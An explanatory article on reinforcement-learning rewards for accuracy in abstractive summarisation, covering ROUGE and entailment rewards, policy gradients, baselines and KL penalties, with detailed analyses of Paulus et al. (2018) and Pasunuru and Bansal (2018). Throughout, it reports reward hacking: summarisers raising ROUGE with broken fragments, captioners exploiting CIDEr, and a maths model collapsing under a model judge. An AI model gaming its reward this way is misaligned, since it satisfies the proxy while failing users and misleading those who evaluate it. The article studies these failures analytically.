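# Reinforcement learning rewards for factual accuracy in abstractive summarisation and text generation

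## How a text generator is trained by reward, and what "accurate" can mean

Automatic summarisation is the task of turning a text into a shorter one that keeps its most important information. Neural networks became the main method in the second half of the 2010s. They write fluent summaries word by word, but some of what they write is not supported by the source text. One remedy is reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the network's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers have also used it for longer texts, such as answers to factual questions. Reinforcement learning can improve accuracy only as far as the score tracks accuracy, and "accuracy" has two meanings, so a text is sometimes accurate in one sense but not the other.

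### Faithful to the source, or true of the world

The source is the text to summarise. An extractive summary consists of passages copied from it, while an abstractive summary puts its content into new words. Copying mostly guarantees agreement with the source, as Cao (2021) points out in *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency*, but an abstractive system can distort or add information. Datasets for training these systems pair each source with a reference, a human-written summary. Two English news datasets recur in the literature. CNN/DailyMail has more than 300,000 articles with their bullet-point highlights, and XSum has 226,711 BBC articles, each with its single-sentence introduction.

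Suppose a news item reads, in full: "The Arno burst its banks on Friday and flooded cellars in Florence." A system produces the summary "The Arno, which also flows through Pisa, flooded cellars in Florence." The river does flow through Pisa, but this isn't in the item. The summary is factual, because every statement in it is true, but it is not faithful, because the source does not support every statement in it. Many papers call faithfulness "factual consistency". A summary can also be faithful but not factual, for example if it repeats "Friday" when the reporter got the day wrong.

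"Hallucination" can mean either failure. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for any span that the source does not support. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent material from the source, and extrinsic ones add material from elsewhere, like Pisa above. Three annotators judged the references and four systems' summaries for 500 XSum articles. Depending on the system, 73% to 79% of the summaries contained a hallucination on which all three annotators agreed, as did 77% of the references. The journalists who wrote those introductory sentences knew things that the article left out, such as the year of a London mayoral election.

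The journalists' additions were presumably true, but even for the best of the four systems, over 90% of the hallucinations were erroneous. Maynez and colleagues nevertheless argue that a summary may draw on background knowledge as long as the result is factual, and they note that the field has no consensus on this. Anyone who designs a reward has to decide whether to allow true additions from outside the source, because a reward for faithfulness penalises the remark about Pisa and a reward for factuality does not.

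### What next-token training leaves out

A text generator produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the source and the tokens so far. The standard way to train it is to show it the references and minimise

loss = −Σ log p(next reference token | source, earlier reference tokens).

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, identified two weaknesses in this approach. They named the first exposure bias. During training, the earlier tokens come from the reference, so the model always continues correct text. In use, it continues its own output, which may contain kinds of mistakes that were absent from training, and the errors build up. Feeding the model some of its own words during training only partly solves the problem if the target stays fixed.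 If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is still the fifth reference word, so the model learns to write "walk" twice.

The other weakness is that the loss is calculated word by word, while people judge the whole text. This matters a good deal for accuracy. If the next word in the reference is "Goldsmith", the name of a candidate, and the model gives it a probability of 0.1, the loss at that position is −ln 0.1, about 2.3. The loss is the same whether the remaining probability is on "he", which would be harmless, or on "Khan", the name of his rival. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) also criticise the likelihood objective in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* because it does not distinguish making up facts from choosing among synonyms. Where the references themselves contain unsupported details, as most of those in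 XSum do, next-token training teaches the model to add such details too.

### Word overlap as a score

An alternative is to score the finished text. Summaries are usually scored with ROUGE, a family of measures of word overlap with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of this subsequence by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the output gives precision. The usual ROUGE-L score is F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

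If the reference is "profits rose sharply in March" and the output is "profits fell sharply in March", the longest common subsequence is "profits sharply in March", which is four of the five words in each sentence. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8, although the meaning is reversed. A correct paraphrase, "earnings climbed steeply in March", shares only "in March" with the reference and scores 0.4. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, give a similar example of two sentences about a holiday in Hawaii that differ only in the word "not".

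These cases are constructed, but human judgements support the same conclusion. Maynez and colleagues compared automatic scores with their annotators' judgements of faithfulness and found a rank correlation of 0.16 for ROUGE-L, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

### The policy gradient

ROUGE and most other scores of a finished text share a technical obstacle: they are not differentiable. Ordinary training works out how a tiny change in each of the model's parameters would change the loss, and a count of matching words does not vary smoothly in that way. The policy gradient gets around the problem. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the text generator is a policy, each token it picks is an action, and the score of the finished output is the reward. The aim is to raise the expected reward, the average of r(y) over the outputs y that the policy produces. Because the gradient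 of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p,

gradient of expected reward = average of [ r(y) × gradient of log p(y) ].

This formula requires differentiating only the policy's probability. The reward enters as a plain number, so any program can supply it. REINFORCE, the 1992 algorithm built on this formula, samples an output, scores it, and shifts the parameters to make that output more likely in proportion to the score.

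In this basic form, the method is noisy. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, every sampled output is made more likely, even a bad one, and the good outputs come out ahead only after very many samples. The fix is to subtract a baseline b from the reward and use r(y) − b, called the advantage. Outputs that score above the baseline then become more likely, and those below it less likely. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, show that this does not change the expected gradient as long as b does not depend on the sampled output. The baseline contributes b times the gradient of the sum of all the output probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always 1. Subtracting the baseline can also make the gradient estimate far less noisy.

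Three baselines matter for the history of accuracy rewards.

In self-critical training, Rennie and colleagues compare each sample's score with that of the model's own greedy output, the text it produces by taking the most probable token at every step. A sample gains probability only if it scores higher than this output, which is what the model would currently produce in use. The method requires one extra pass through the model.

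Another option is a value network, a second model that learns to predict the reward from the text so far, giving each token its own baseline. Stiennon and colleagues train one alongside their summariser using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that also caps how much a single update can change a token's probability. A value network takes a lot of extra computation because it is typically as large as the policy itself, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

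DeepSeek introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) in 2024 to reduce that overhead. It draws several outputs for the same input and uses their mean score as the baseline. The original version also divides by the spread of the scores. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, omit the division and make one update per batch, which reduces the method to plain REINFORCE with a group mean. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that when all outputs in a group succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal, which matters for strict pass-or-fail rewards.

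This example scores a group of four sentences in two ways. The source reports a sharp rise in profits in March, and the reference is "profits rose sharply in March". The source check is a hypothetical, perfect one that gives a sentence 1 if the source supports it and 0 otherwise.

| Sampled output | ROUGE-L | Advantage (mean 0.6) | Source check | Advantage (mean 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| profits rose sharply in March | 1.0 | +0.4 | 1 | +0.25 |
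| profits fell sharply in March | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.75 |
| earnings climbed steeply in March | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1 | +0.25 |
| March brought much higher earnings | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1 | +0.25 |

With ROUGE-L as the reward, the one false sentence gains probability and two true ones lose it.

Suppose that after "profits" the policy gives "rose" a probability of 0.5, "fell" 0.3 and "jumped" 0.2, and no other word is possible. The network computes these probabilities from raw scores, by exponentiating the scores and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The policy gradient changes a sampled word's raw score by step size × advantage × (1 − its probability), and every other word's score by −step size × advantage × that word's probability. With a step size of 1 and the ROUGE-L advantage of +0.2, sampling the false sentence changes the raw score of "fell" by 0.2 × 0.7 = +0.14, "rose" by −0.10 and "jumped"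 by −0.04. The new probabilities are 0.35 for "fell", 0.46 for "rose" and 0.19 for "jumped". With the source check's advantage of −0.75, sampling the same sentence lowers the probability of "fell" from 0.30 to 0.16.

The first sample in the table also includes "profits", and it raises the probability of "rose" as the next word. Adding its contribution leaves the probability of "fell" at 0.30 under ROUGE-L, almost exactly where it started, and at 0.14 under the source check. So in this group, rewarding word overlap does almost nothing to discourage falsehoods, though it does not necessarily teach the model to write them.

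Reward training assumes a model that can already write. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word sentences, and a model that starts by choosing words at random will almost never produce one worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues could not get REINFORCE to converge from such a start. They began with next-token training, then applied the reward to the last words of each sentence and gradually extended it backwards. On a headline-writing task this raised ROUGE-2 from 13.0 to 16.2. But training on ROUGE lowered the headlines' score on BLEU, a closely related word-overlap measure common in translation. The model with ordinary training scored 8.2 on BLEU, the model rewarded for BLEU scored 9.3, and the model rewarded for ROUGE scored 5.8.

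### Entailment, the KL penalty and reward hacking

A faithfulness score has to account for meaning, and researchers first turned to the entailment classifier, also called an NLI (natural language inference) model. It takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. With the source as premise and the summary as hypothesis, the probability of implication can serve as a faithfulness score. In a comparison by Maynez and colleagues, such a score had a rank correlation of 0.43 with human verdicts, which is only moderate but well above ROUGE-L's 0.16. Using it to pick the best of four systems' summaries for each article raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% (for the best single system) to 31.5%, but lowered the ROUGE score.

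Entailment classifiers from that period were trained on pairs of single sentences and performed poorly when the premise was a whole article. Huang and colleagues add that these classifiers rely on shared words as a cue. Even with a perfect classifier, a model could score well by copying the document's first sentence, which the document always entails. Maynez and colleagues therefore advise combining entailment with a reference-based score.

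A policy under training will find such shortcuts if they pay, which is why many set-ups charge it for straying. The KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) compares the policy with the model it started from. Stiennon and colleagues write the full reward as

R = r − β × log( probability under the policy / probability under the starting model ).

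With β at 0.05, an output that training has made ten times as likely receives a penalty of 0.05 × ln 10, or about 0.12. They say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing and keeps its outputs close to the kind that their scoring model saw in training. Its drawback is that it slows learning. Lambert (2025) reports in the 2026 edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most training on human preferences still includes the penalty, while many projects that train on checkable answers, such as mathematics, have switched it off.

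The automatic score is a proxy reward: training optimises it in place of the quality that people want and cannot compute. Reward hacking is what happens when the proxy rises while that quality stays flat or falls. Ackermann and colleagues show a stark case. They trained a small model on school mathematics with a larger language model as the judge, and the share of correct answers collapsed during training even though the judge had the right answer in front of it. Lambert separates this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward does well on new examples too, by a measure that was wrong to begin with. (Experiments from 2020 onwards have traced how the gap grows as optimisation continues.)

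### Where the designs differ

Attempts to reward accuracy since 2018 use largely the same methods but differ in a few decisions. The most consequential is what to compare the output with. Every dataset includes references, but a reward computed against a reference inherits any errors or added information in it. Comparing the output with the source measures faithfulness directly. Measuring factuality requires outside evidence, such as web pages, so the result depends on what the search finds.

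Designers also choose how finely to score the text. A single score for a whole summary takes little computation, but without a value network every token receives the same advantage, so the correct words in a sentence with one wrong date lose as much credit as the date. Scoring each claim or passage separately locates the error, provided the program that splits and checks the text is reliable.

Training must also constrain the policy. Paulus and colleagues (2018) keep the next-token loss as part of the training objective, and Roit and colleagues (2023) combine an entailment reward with a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues drop the KL penalty and instead steer training away from solutions where a small change in the model would change the reward sharply. Others add a second reward, for example for the amount of detail, so that the policy cannot score well by saying very little.

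## A word-overlap reward: Paulus et al. (2018)

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* by Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) used ROUGE-L, the summary's word overlap with the reference, as its reward. Human raters judged only how readable and relevant the summaries were. Neither the training nor the evaluation checked whether a statement was true or supported by the article, so the paper is not an early attempt to push text generators towards accuracy, though writers on factual accuracy often cite it as one.

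Paulus and colleagues, at the software company Salesforce, set out to fix repetition in neural summarisers. Summarisers of the time could write a headline, but over several sentences they tended to repeat phrases and lose coherence. The team changed the network so that it kept track of the parts of the article it had already used and the words it had already written, barred it from producing the same three-word sequence twice, and added training by reward. The paper came out as a preprint in 2017 and at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018. Later summarisers used its way of combining a reward with next-token training, and its results are an early, well-documented case of a score rising while the summaries got worse.

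### From captions and translations to long summaries

The method had three forerunners. The first was by Ranzato and colleagues (2015), who gradually replaced the next-token loss with the reward. Their baseline was a small linear model that predicted the reward from the network's internal state.

Rennie and colleagues simplified this in 2016 for image captions. Their self-critical baseline did not need the extra model, and they found they could also do without the gradual handover. They raised the best CIDEr score on the public captioning leaderboard from 104.9 to 114.7. CIDEr counts word sequences shared with human captions and gives rare ones more weight.

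They also saw their model exploit the reward. At first the scoring program ignored the end-of-sentence marker, and fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gains, even though CIDEr has safeguards against this. Counting the marker as a word fixed the problem by making incomplete sentences score much lower. Training on a different overlap measure, METEOR, gave the best METEOR score (25.9, against 24.1 with ordinary training) but lowered CIDEr from 90.9 to 80.5.

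The third forerunner was *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). The Google team kept the next-token objective during reward training, with a weight of 0.017, to make training more stable. On English-to-French translation, the reward raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating, on a scale from 0 to 6, fell from 4.46 to 4.44. The raters saw only 500 sentences and the BLEU gain was small, so the result does not prove that the reward failed to improve translation quality. Still, the team was worried enough by it to leave reward training out of their experiments on Google's production data.

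### The two losses

For each training article, the model of Paulus and colleagues writes two summaries: yˢ, sampled at random from its own probabilities, and ŷ, its greedy output. Comparing each with the reference gives two ROUGE-L scores, r(yˢ) and r(ŷ), and the self-critical loss is

L_rl = ( r(ŷ) − r(yˢ) ) × Σ log p(next sampled token | article, earlier sampled tokens).

Training lowers this loss. Suppose the greedy summary scores 0.35. If the sample scores 0.40, the bracket is −0.05, and the loss falls when the sample becomes more probable. If the sample scores 0.30, the bracket is +0.05, and the loss falls when the sample becomes less probable. If the two scores are equal, the loss is zero and the pair does not change the model.

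The authors saw a danger in this loss. A model can raise its ROUGE score without writing anything more readable or relevant, so they mixed in the ordinary next-token loss, L_ml:

L_mixed = γ × L_rl + (1 − γ) × L_ml, with γ = 0.9984.

The likelihood term has more influence than its weight of 0.0016 suggests. The reward term's weight is 624 times larger, but Paulus et al. describe γ as a scaling factor that compensates for the large difference in size between the two losses. In L_ml, the log-probability of each reference token counts in full, whereas in L_rl, the log-probability of each sampled token is multiplied by the difference between two ROUGE scores. If that difference is 0.05, the reward term acts on each token with a strength of 0.9984 × 0.05, or about 0.05, which is about 31 times the likelihood term's 0.0016. If the difference is 0.01, the ratio is about 6 to 1, and if the two summaries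 score the same, only the likelihood term remains. The likelihood term also moves the model towards the same reference every time an article comes up, while the reward term moves it towards or away from a new sample each time.

The likelihood term trains the model to predict the next word from the article and the words so far. Paulus et al. expected this to keep the summaries natural, which is plausible. After "Lewis Hamilton has", a human-written reference continues with a verb and almost never with a full stop, so each such example makes the model more likely to produce a verb and less likely to break off. But neither term checks whether the verb is true of Hamilton. Both use the reference as their standard, and neither compares the finished summary with the article, which serves only as the model's input.

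### Higher scores, worse summaries

Paulus and colleagues trained three versions of the same network on 287,113 CNN/DailyMail articles. The first had only next-token training. The other two started from a model trained that way and continued with either the reward alone or the mixed loss. For the human ratings, they picked 100 test articles at random and recruited raters through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article). The raters could see the article and the reference summary but didn't know which system had written each summary.

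| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training with the reward raised ROUGE-L, the score it was designed to increase, by 3.59 points and ROUGE-1 by 2.86. The model's ROUGE-1 rose from just below to well above 39.2, the score obtained by copying the first three sentences of each article.

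Yet the reward-only model, which had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores, produced the least readable summaries by a wide margin. Their most common fault was a string of short, broken-off sentences towards the end. Raters also thought these summaries captured less of the article, even though they contained more of the reference's words. The drop in relevance is more surprising than the poor readability, because overlap with the reference should at least indicate whether a summary covers the right material. This is reward hacking that harmed readability and relevance, but nobody measured accuracy.

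The mixed model kept a little over half of the gain in ROUGE-1 and received the best ratings for both readability and relevance. It leads the likelihood-only model by just 0.28 points for readability and 0.31 for relevance, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so it is only safe to conclude that adding the likelihood term reversed the drop in ratings caused by training on the reward alone. The abstract reports a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and higher human ratings of quality without making clear that the score is from the reward-only model and the ratings are from the mixed model.

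On a second dataset, of New York Times articles with shorter abstracts, training with the mixed loss gave almost as much word overlap as training with the reward alone. ROUGE-1 was 44.26 with likelihood only, 47.22 with the reward only and 47.03 with both. The paper has no human ratings for these summaries.

Paulus et al. also tried ROUGE-2, the overlap in pairs of adjacent words, as the reward. The resulting summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. Paulus et al. do not explain why. A reward based on recall would encourage this behaviour, since extra words can only add matches, but they do not specify whether the reward was recall or F1.

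### The Jenson Button example

The summaries of one test article show how the three kinds of training affected factual accuracy. The article is about the Formula 1 race in Bahrain, which McLaren driver Jenson Button could not start because of a technical failure. He spent much of the race commenting on Twitter. The article also reports that Lewis Hamilton had out-qualified and finished ahead of his Mercedes team-mate Nico Rosberg at every race that season, and that Rosberg had beaten Hamilton only once in the 11 races since the two collided in Belgium.

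The likelihood-only summary has a ROUGE-1 score of 41.58. It ends with the claim that Button "has been in Azerbaijan for the first time since 2013". According to the reference, Formula 1 was due to debut in Azerbaijan the following season.

The reward-only summary scores 50.00, the highest of the three. It opens with two sound sentences, taken nearly word for word from the article, and then breaks into fragments: "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain. Lewis Hamilton has." It ends in stray full stops and single words such as "In" and "And". The fragments about Button are false, since he did not take part in the race. But the reference contains the sentence "Lewis Hamilton has out-qualified and finished ahead of Mercedes team-mate Nico Rosberg", followed by "at every race this season". The false fragments share eight words with it in the same order: "has", "out-qualified",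 "finished", "ahead", "of", "Nico", "Rosberg" and "at". All eight raise a word-overlap score, and putting "Button" in place of "Hamilton" makes the statement false but lowers the score very little.

The mixed summary scores 44.00 and reads much better, with four sentences and no stray fragments. One of the sentences is "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain." In the article, the team-mates are Hamilton and Rosberg, and the 11 races are those since the crash in Belgium. Maynez and colleagues would call this error an intrinsic hallucination, because it misrepresents material from the article.

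The network's design may partly explain why the error takes this form. The network can copy words directly from the article, and it was trained to copy names this way. Copying protects against invented names, but the model can still attach a real name to the wrong event.

All three summaries contain a false statement, including the one from the model trained without a reward, so the example does not show that the reward made the model less accurate. In this example, the likelihood term restored fluency but left a factual error in place. Paulus et al. did not count errors, so we don't know how often this happened across the test set.

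### What later work kept

Other summarisation researchers quickly adopted the method. Celikyilmaz, Bosselut and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Communicating Agents for Abstractive Summarization*, kept both the self-critical loss and the mixed loss. They tried γ values of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 and chose 0.97. They also noted that the earlier reward-only model had scored higher on ROUGE-L without producing better summaries. They still used ROUGE as the reward, but rewarded each sentence by how much it raised the score of the summary so far, so a sentence that repeated earlier content received little reward.

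Jiang and Bansal (2018), in *Closed-Book Training to Improve Summarization Encoder Memory*, adopted the ROUGE-L reward, the mixed loss and the value 0.9984. They explained that training on the reward alone produces summaries that score well but are not fluent. On CNN/DailyMail, the reward added only about 0.3 to 0.6 points of ROUGE-1. It added 2.8 and 3.9 points when they tested two of their models on DUC-2002, a smaller set of news articles, without further training.

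*A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) found a similar benefit in translation. Adding the likelihood objective to the reward stabilised training and raised BLEU by between 0.16 and 0.32 on three language pairs, with the best results at a mixing weight of 0.3. The best weight evidently depends on the task and on the scale of the reward. Later systems used a KL penalty instead to keep the policy close to fluent text.

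Later work also kept the self-critical baseline in modified form. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) replaced the greedy output's score with a different baseline that worked better and required no extra computation. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) still used the method, with the mean reward of several sampled captions as the baseline. GRPO similarly uses the mean reward of a group of samples.

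Evaluation was slower to change. Celikyilmaz and colleagues asked their raters about redundancy, coherence, focus and overall quality, but not correctness. Jiang and Bansal included correctness, but only as one of several factors in a single overall preference.

In *SummEval* (2020), Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues had three experts rate summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the article, which they called consistency. One of the systems rated, from *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (2018), extends the model by Paulus and colleagues. It scored 3.27, the lowest of all the systems. The pointer-generator network, an older summariser trained without a reward, scored 4.65 despite a lower ROUGE-L (36.0 against 37.3).

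That comparison cannot show that the ROUGE reward caused the low consistency score, because the extended model was also rewarded for using wording that was not in the article. Systems with a larger share of new word pairs tended to be less consistent (a rank correlation of −0.54), so the reward for new wording may account for much of the low score. Jiang and Bansal's system is also a clear counter-example to the idea that a ROUGE reward must lower consistency. It scored 4.95, and Fabbri and colleagues generally chose the version of each system with the highest ROUGE-L, which in this case would be one trained with a reward.

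Their data do show that ROUGE-L is a poor measure of faithfulness. Across systems, its rank correlation with the experts' consistency ratings was 0.15, the lowest of any ROUGE variant they tested. ROUGE-2, the reward that had produced overlong summaries, reached 0.59. Even a perfect match with the reference would not guarantee a faithful summary, since the experts rated the references only 4.47 for consistency, partly because they contained links and teasers for other articles. A ROUGE reward could still make a single system more faithful despite the weak correlation across systems, and in a later experiment on radiology reports, one did raise factual scores.

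## An entailment reward computed against the reference summary: Pasunuru and Bansal (2018)

ROUGE measures word overlap, so the natural next step was to reward a summary for its meaning. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) did this for news articles by using an entailment classifier to check whether the reference summary, rather than the article, implied the generated summary. Their model scored higher on word overlap, and human raters preferred its summaries to those of an older system. Pasunuru and Bansal did not separately test whether the summaries were more faithful to the articles.

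### From video captions to news summaries

The idea came from earlier work on video captioning. Pasunuru and Bansal (2017), in *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards*, used CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions, as a reward and found that it gave high scores to captions with one badly wrong word. A person had described one video as "a man and a woman is swimming in the pool". During training the model produced "a man and a whale are swimming in a pool", which scored 192.5, more than twice the average for a model without reward training. An entailment classifier gave a probability of 0.02 that the human caption implied this one.

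To fix this, they subtracted a fixed penalty from the CIDEr score whenever the entailment probability fell below 0.33. Each video had 20 or 40 human captions, and they used the highest probability among them. In 250 blind comparisons on the larger dataset, raters found the caption from the corrected reward more relevant in 18.4% of cases and the one from plain CIDEr more relevant in 11.6%. They saw no difference in the other 70%. The gain is small, but it clearly came from the entailment correction, which was the only difference between the two models.

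A video contains no text, so human captions were the only possible premise for the entailment classifier. With a news article, the premise can be either the article or the reference summary. Entailment was also easier to classify for captions, where the classifier was 92% accurate. The version for summaries was 74.5% accurate on a standard test of sentence pairs from many kinds of writing.

### Two rewards

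ROUGESal, the first of the two new rewards, is a version of ROUGE-L that gives important words more weight. The weights come from a model trained on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages in which people have marked the answers. Pasunuru and Bansal treated these answers, which average 3.2 words, as examples of important information. The model estimates the probability that each word in a sentence belongs to an answer. ROUGESal adds up these probabilities for the words in the longest common subsequence, then divides by the total for the reference to get recall and by the total for the output to get precision.

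Suppose the reference is "Hamilton beat Rosberg in Bahrain", and the weights are 0.6 for each name and 0.1 for every other word. "Button beat Rosberg in Bahrain" and "Hamilton trailed Rosberg in Bahrain" each match four of the five words, so both score 0.8 on ROUGE-L, but they score 0.70 and 0.95 on ROUGESal. ROUGESal penalises the wrong name more than ROUGE-L does and the wrong verb less, although both sentences are false. It therefore rewards a summary for mentioning the right people and places, regardless of what it claims about them. The weights are also rough, since the model's accuracy at identifying the SQuAD answers was only 16.87%.

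The second reward, Entail, uses the classifier. The whole reference is the premise, and each sentence of the generated summary is a hypothesis:

Entail = average over generated sentences of p(reference entails sentence) × (generated length / reference length).

Pasunuru and Bansal also tried the full article as the premise, but it worked less well. They thought this was most likely because the classifier had not seen such long premises in training. They don't say how they measured performance. If they used ROUGE, the reference summary had a built-in advantage as the premise, because ROUGE compares the output with that same reference.

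Their other reason for using the reference was that entailment is transitive. If the article entails the reference, and the reference entails the generated sentence, then the article entails the generated sentence too. They could therefore compare the generated sentence with the short reference instead of the full article.

### Does the reference stand in for the article?

The logic is valid, but it assumes that the article supports everything in the reference. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had three annotators judge each of a hundred references from CNN/DailyMail, the dataset that Pasunuru and Bansal used. The annotators rated 84% of these references as faithful, compared with 94% and 97% of the summaries from two models trained on such references. For XSum, they rated only 37% of the references as faithful.

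One of the faulty references that Fabbri and colleagues reprint states that an incident between American and Russian aircraft "occurred on april 7". Their experts rated this reference 1.7 out of 5 for consistency, apparently because the article does not give the date. A generated summary that repeated "April 7" would follow from the reference, so Entail would reward the unsupported date.

Even when a reference is flawless and everything it entails also follows from the article, the article can support many statements that the reference does not entail. Suppose an article about a flood in Florence reports that cellars filled with water and that the city closed two bridges, and the reference mentions only the cellars. The sentence "The city closed two bridges" is faithful to the article, but a perfect classifier would score it 0, the same as an invention, because the reference does not entail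 it.

This case seems to be common. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) asked nine crowdworkers to check each of 100 pointer-generator summaries against its article, and found errors in only 8% of them. When Pasunuru and Bansal scored the same system's summaries against the references, the average entailment probability was 27.33%. The two figures measure different things, and classifier errors account for some of the gap. But if at least nine in ten summaries are correct and the average score is about a quarter, the reward must be low for many accurate summaries, because it measures agreement with the reference's choice of content as well as truth.

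Entailment itself is also transitive, but a classifier's estimates of it need not be. Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021), in *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality*, trained classifiers on single steps of inference and tested them on two-step chains, which they did not handle consistently. For instance, "Jo knows that Ann or Bob left" does not imply "Bob left", but a classifier that relies on shared words can conclude that it does.

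Falke and colleagues tested the type of classifier behind the Entail reward directly on summaries. They took 107 articles for which a summariser had produced both correct and incorrect candidates, and had the classifier choose the best of five candidates for each article. It chose an incorrect one 51.4% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a random choice and 42.1% for the summariser's own ranking. One article said that a house built for a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection a day after his death. The classifier gave a probability of 96% to the incorrect claim that the house "was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing", and 86% to the correct alternative.

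Falke and colleagues trained their copy only on image captions and compared summaries with single sentences from the article, so the version used in the Entail reward may have done somewhat better. BERT, a newer and much stronger language model, reduced the share of incorrect choices to 28.0% in the same test, which suggests that the problem was largely with the classifiers of the time.

### The length correction

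Very short sentences are easy to entail because they claim so little. Without a correction, a policy could raise its reward by writing almost nothing, and Pasunuru and Bansal added the length ratio to prevent this. These three hypothetical summaries show its effect:

| Length relative to the reference | Average entailment probability | Entail reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
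| 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.675 |

The shortest summary has the highest entailment probability but now receives the lowest reward, as intended. But the ratio keeps rising when a summary grows longer than the reference, so the longest summary receives the highest reward even though its sentences are, on average, the least likely to follow from the reference.

Suppose that the middle summary has four equally long sentences, each with a probability of 0.5. Adding two more sentences of that length, each with a probability of 0.35, produces the summary in the last row. By the classifier's estimate, both additions are more likely to be unsupported than supported, yet they raise the reward from 0.50 to 0.675. When sentences are equally long, the average multiplied by the length is proportional to the sum of the probabilities, so an extra sentence can never lower the reward. The corrected reward therefore credits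 supported material but does not penalise unsupported material. Capping the ratio at 1 would have kept the protection against short summaries and removed the incentive to write long ones.

It is hard to tell whether the trained model exploited this, because Pasunuru and Bansal do not report the length of its summaries. Reward training was brief, using 5,000 articles (less than 2% of the training set) and a very low learning rate. They also kept the mixed loss of Paulus and colleagues, though the next-token loss had a weight of only 0.0001 with the Entail reward, compared with 0.0015 with their ROUGE reward. Fabbri and colleagues later found that summaries from one version of the system averaged 66.6 tokens, against 63.5 for the pointer-generator network, so the summaries in that version did not become much longer.

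### Alternating between rewards

The Entail reward does not measure whether a summary covers the main points, so Pasunuru and Bansal combined it with ROUGE or ROUGESal. They alternated between the two rewards, updating the model with one on one small batch of articles and with the other on the next. This avoided the usual weighted sum, which requires finding weights that suit the rewards' different scales. Each reward had its own self-critical baseline.

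Alternating between the rewards is simple, but it doesn't remove the weighting problem. When the updates are small, one step on each reward changes the model by about as much as a single step on their sum, so alternating is close to using a weighted sum with equal weights. The scales of the rewards therefore still matter. If a sampled summary typically differs from the greedy one by 0.02 in ROUGESal and by 0.10 in Entail, the updates from the Entail batches are about five times as large.

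Pasunuru and Bansal, who invented the method, came to a similar view. *DORB* (Pasunuru, Guo and Bansal, 2020) says that alternating "still needs careful tuning of the mixing ratio". It replaced alternation with a program that chose which reward to train on next according to how much each had recently improved the model's validation scores. Human raters preferred the program's results to those of alternation on two other tasks, writing questions and turning data into text.

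*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) still describes the weighted sum as the dominant practical approach, and lists sensitivity to scale as one of the method's faults. *GDPO* (2026), from NVIDIA, rescales each reward separately within a group of sampled outputs before combining them, and reports better results than standard GRPO in every setting tested.

### What improved

All the reward-trained models started from Pasunuru and Bansal's own version of the pointer-generator network, trained only to predict the next token. These are the results on CNN/DailyMail. METEOR is an overlap measure that also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches.

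| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token only | 39.41 | 17.33 | 36.07 | 18.27 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 39.99 | 17.72 | 36.66 | 18.93 |
| Entail | 39.53 | 17.51 | 36.44 | 20.15 |
| ROUGESal | 40.36 | 17.97 | 37.00 | 19.84 |
| ROUGE-L and Entail | 40.37 | 17.89 | 37.13 | 19.94 |
| ROUGESal and Entail | 40.43 | 18.00 | 37.10 | 20.02 |

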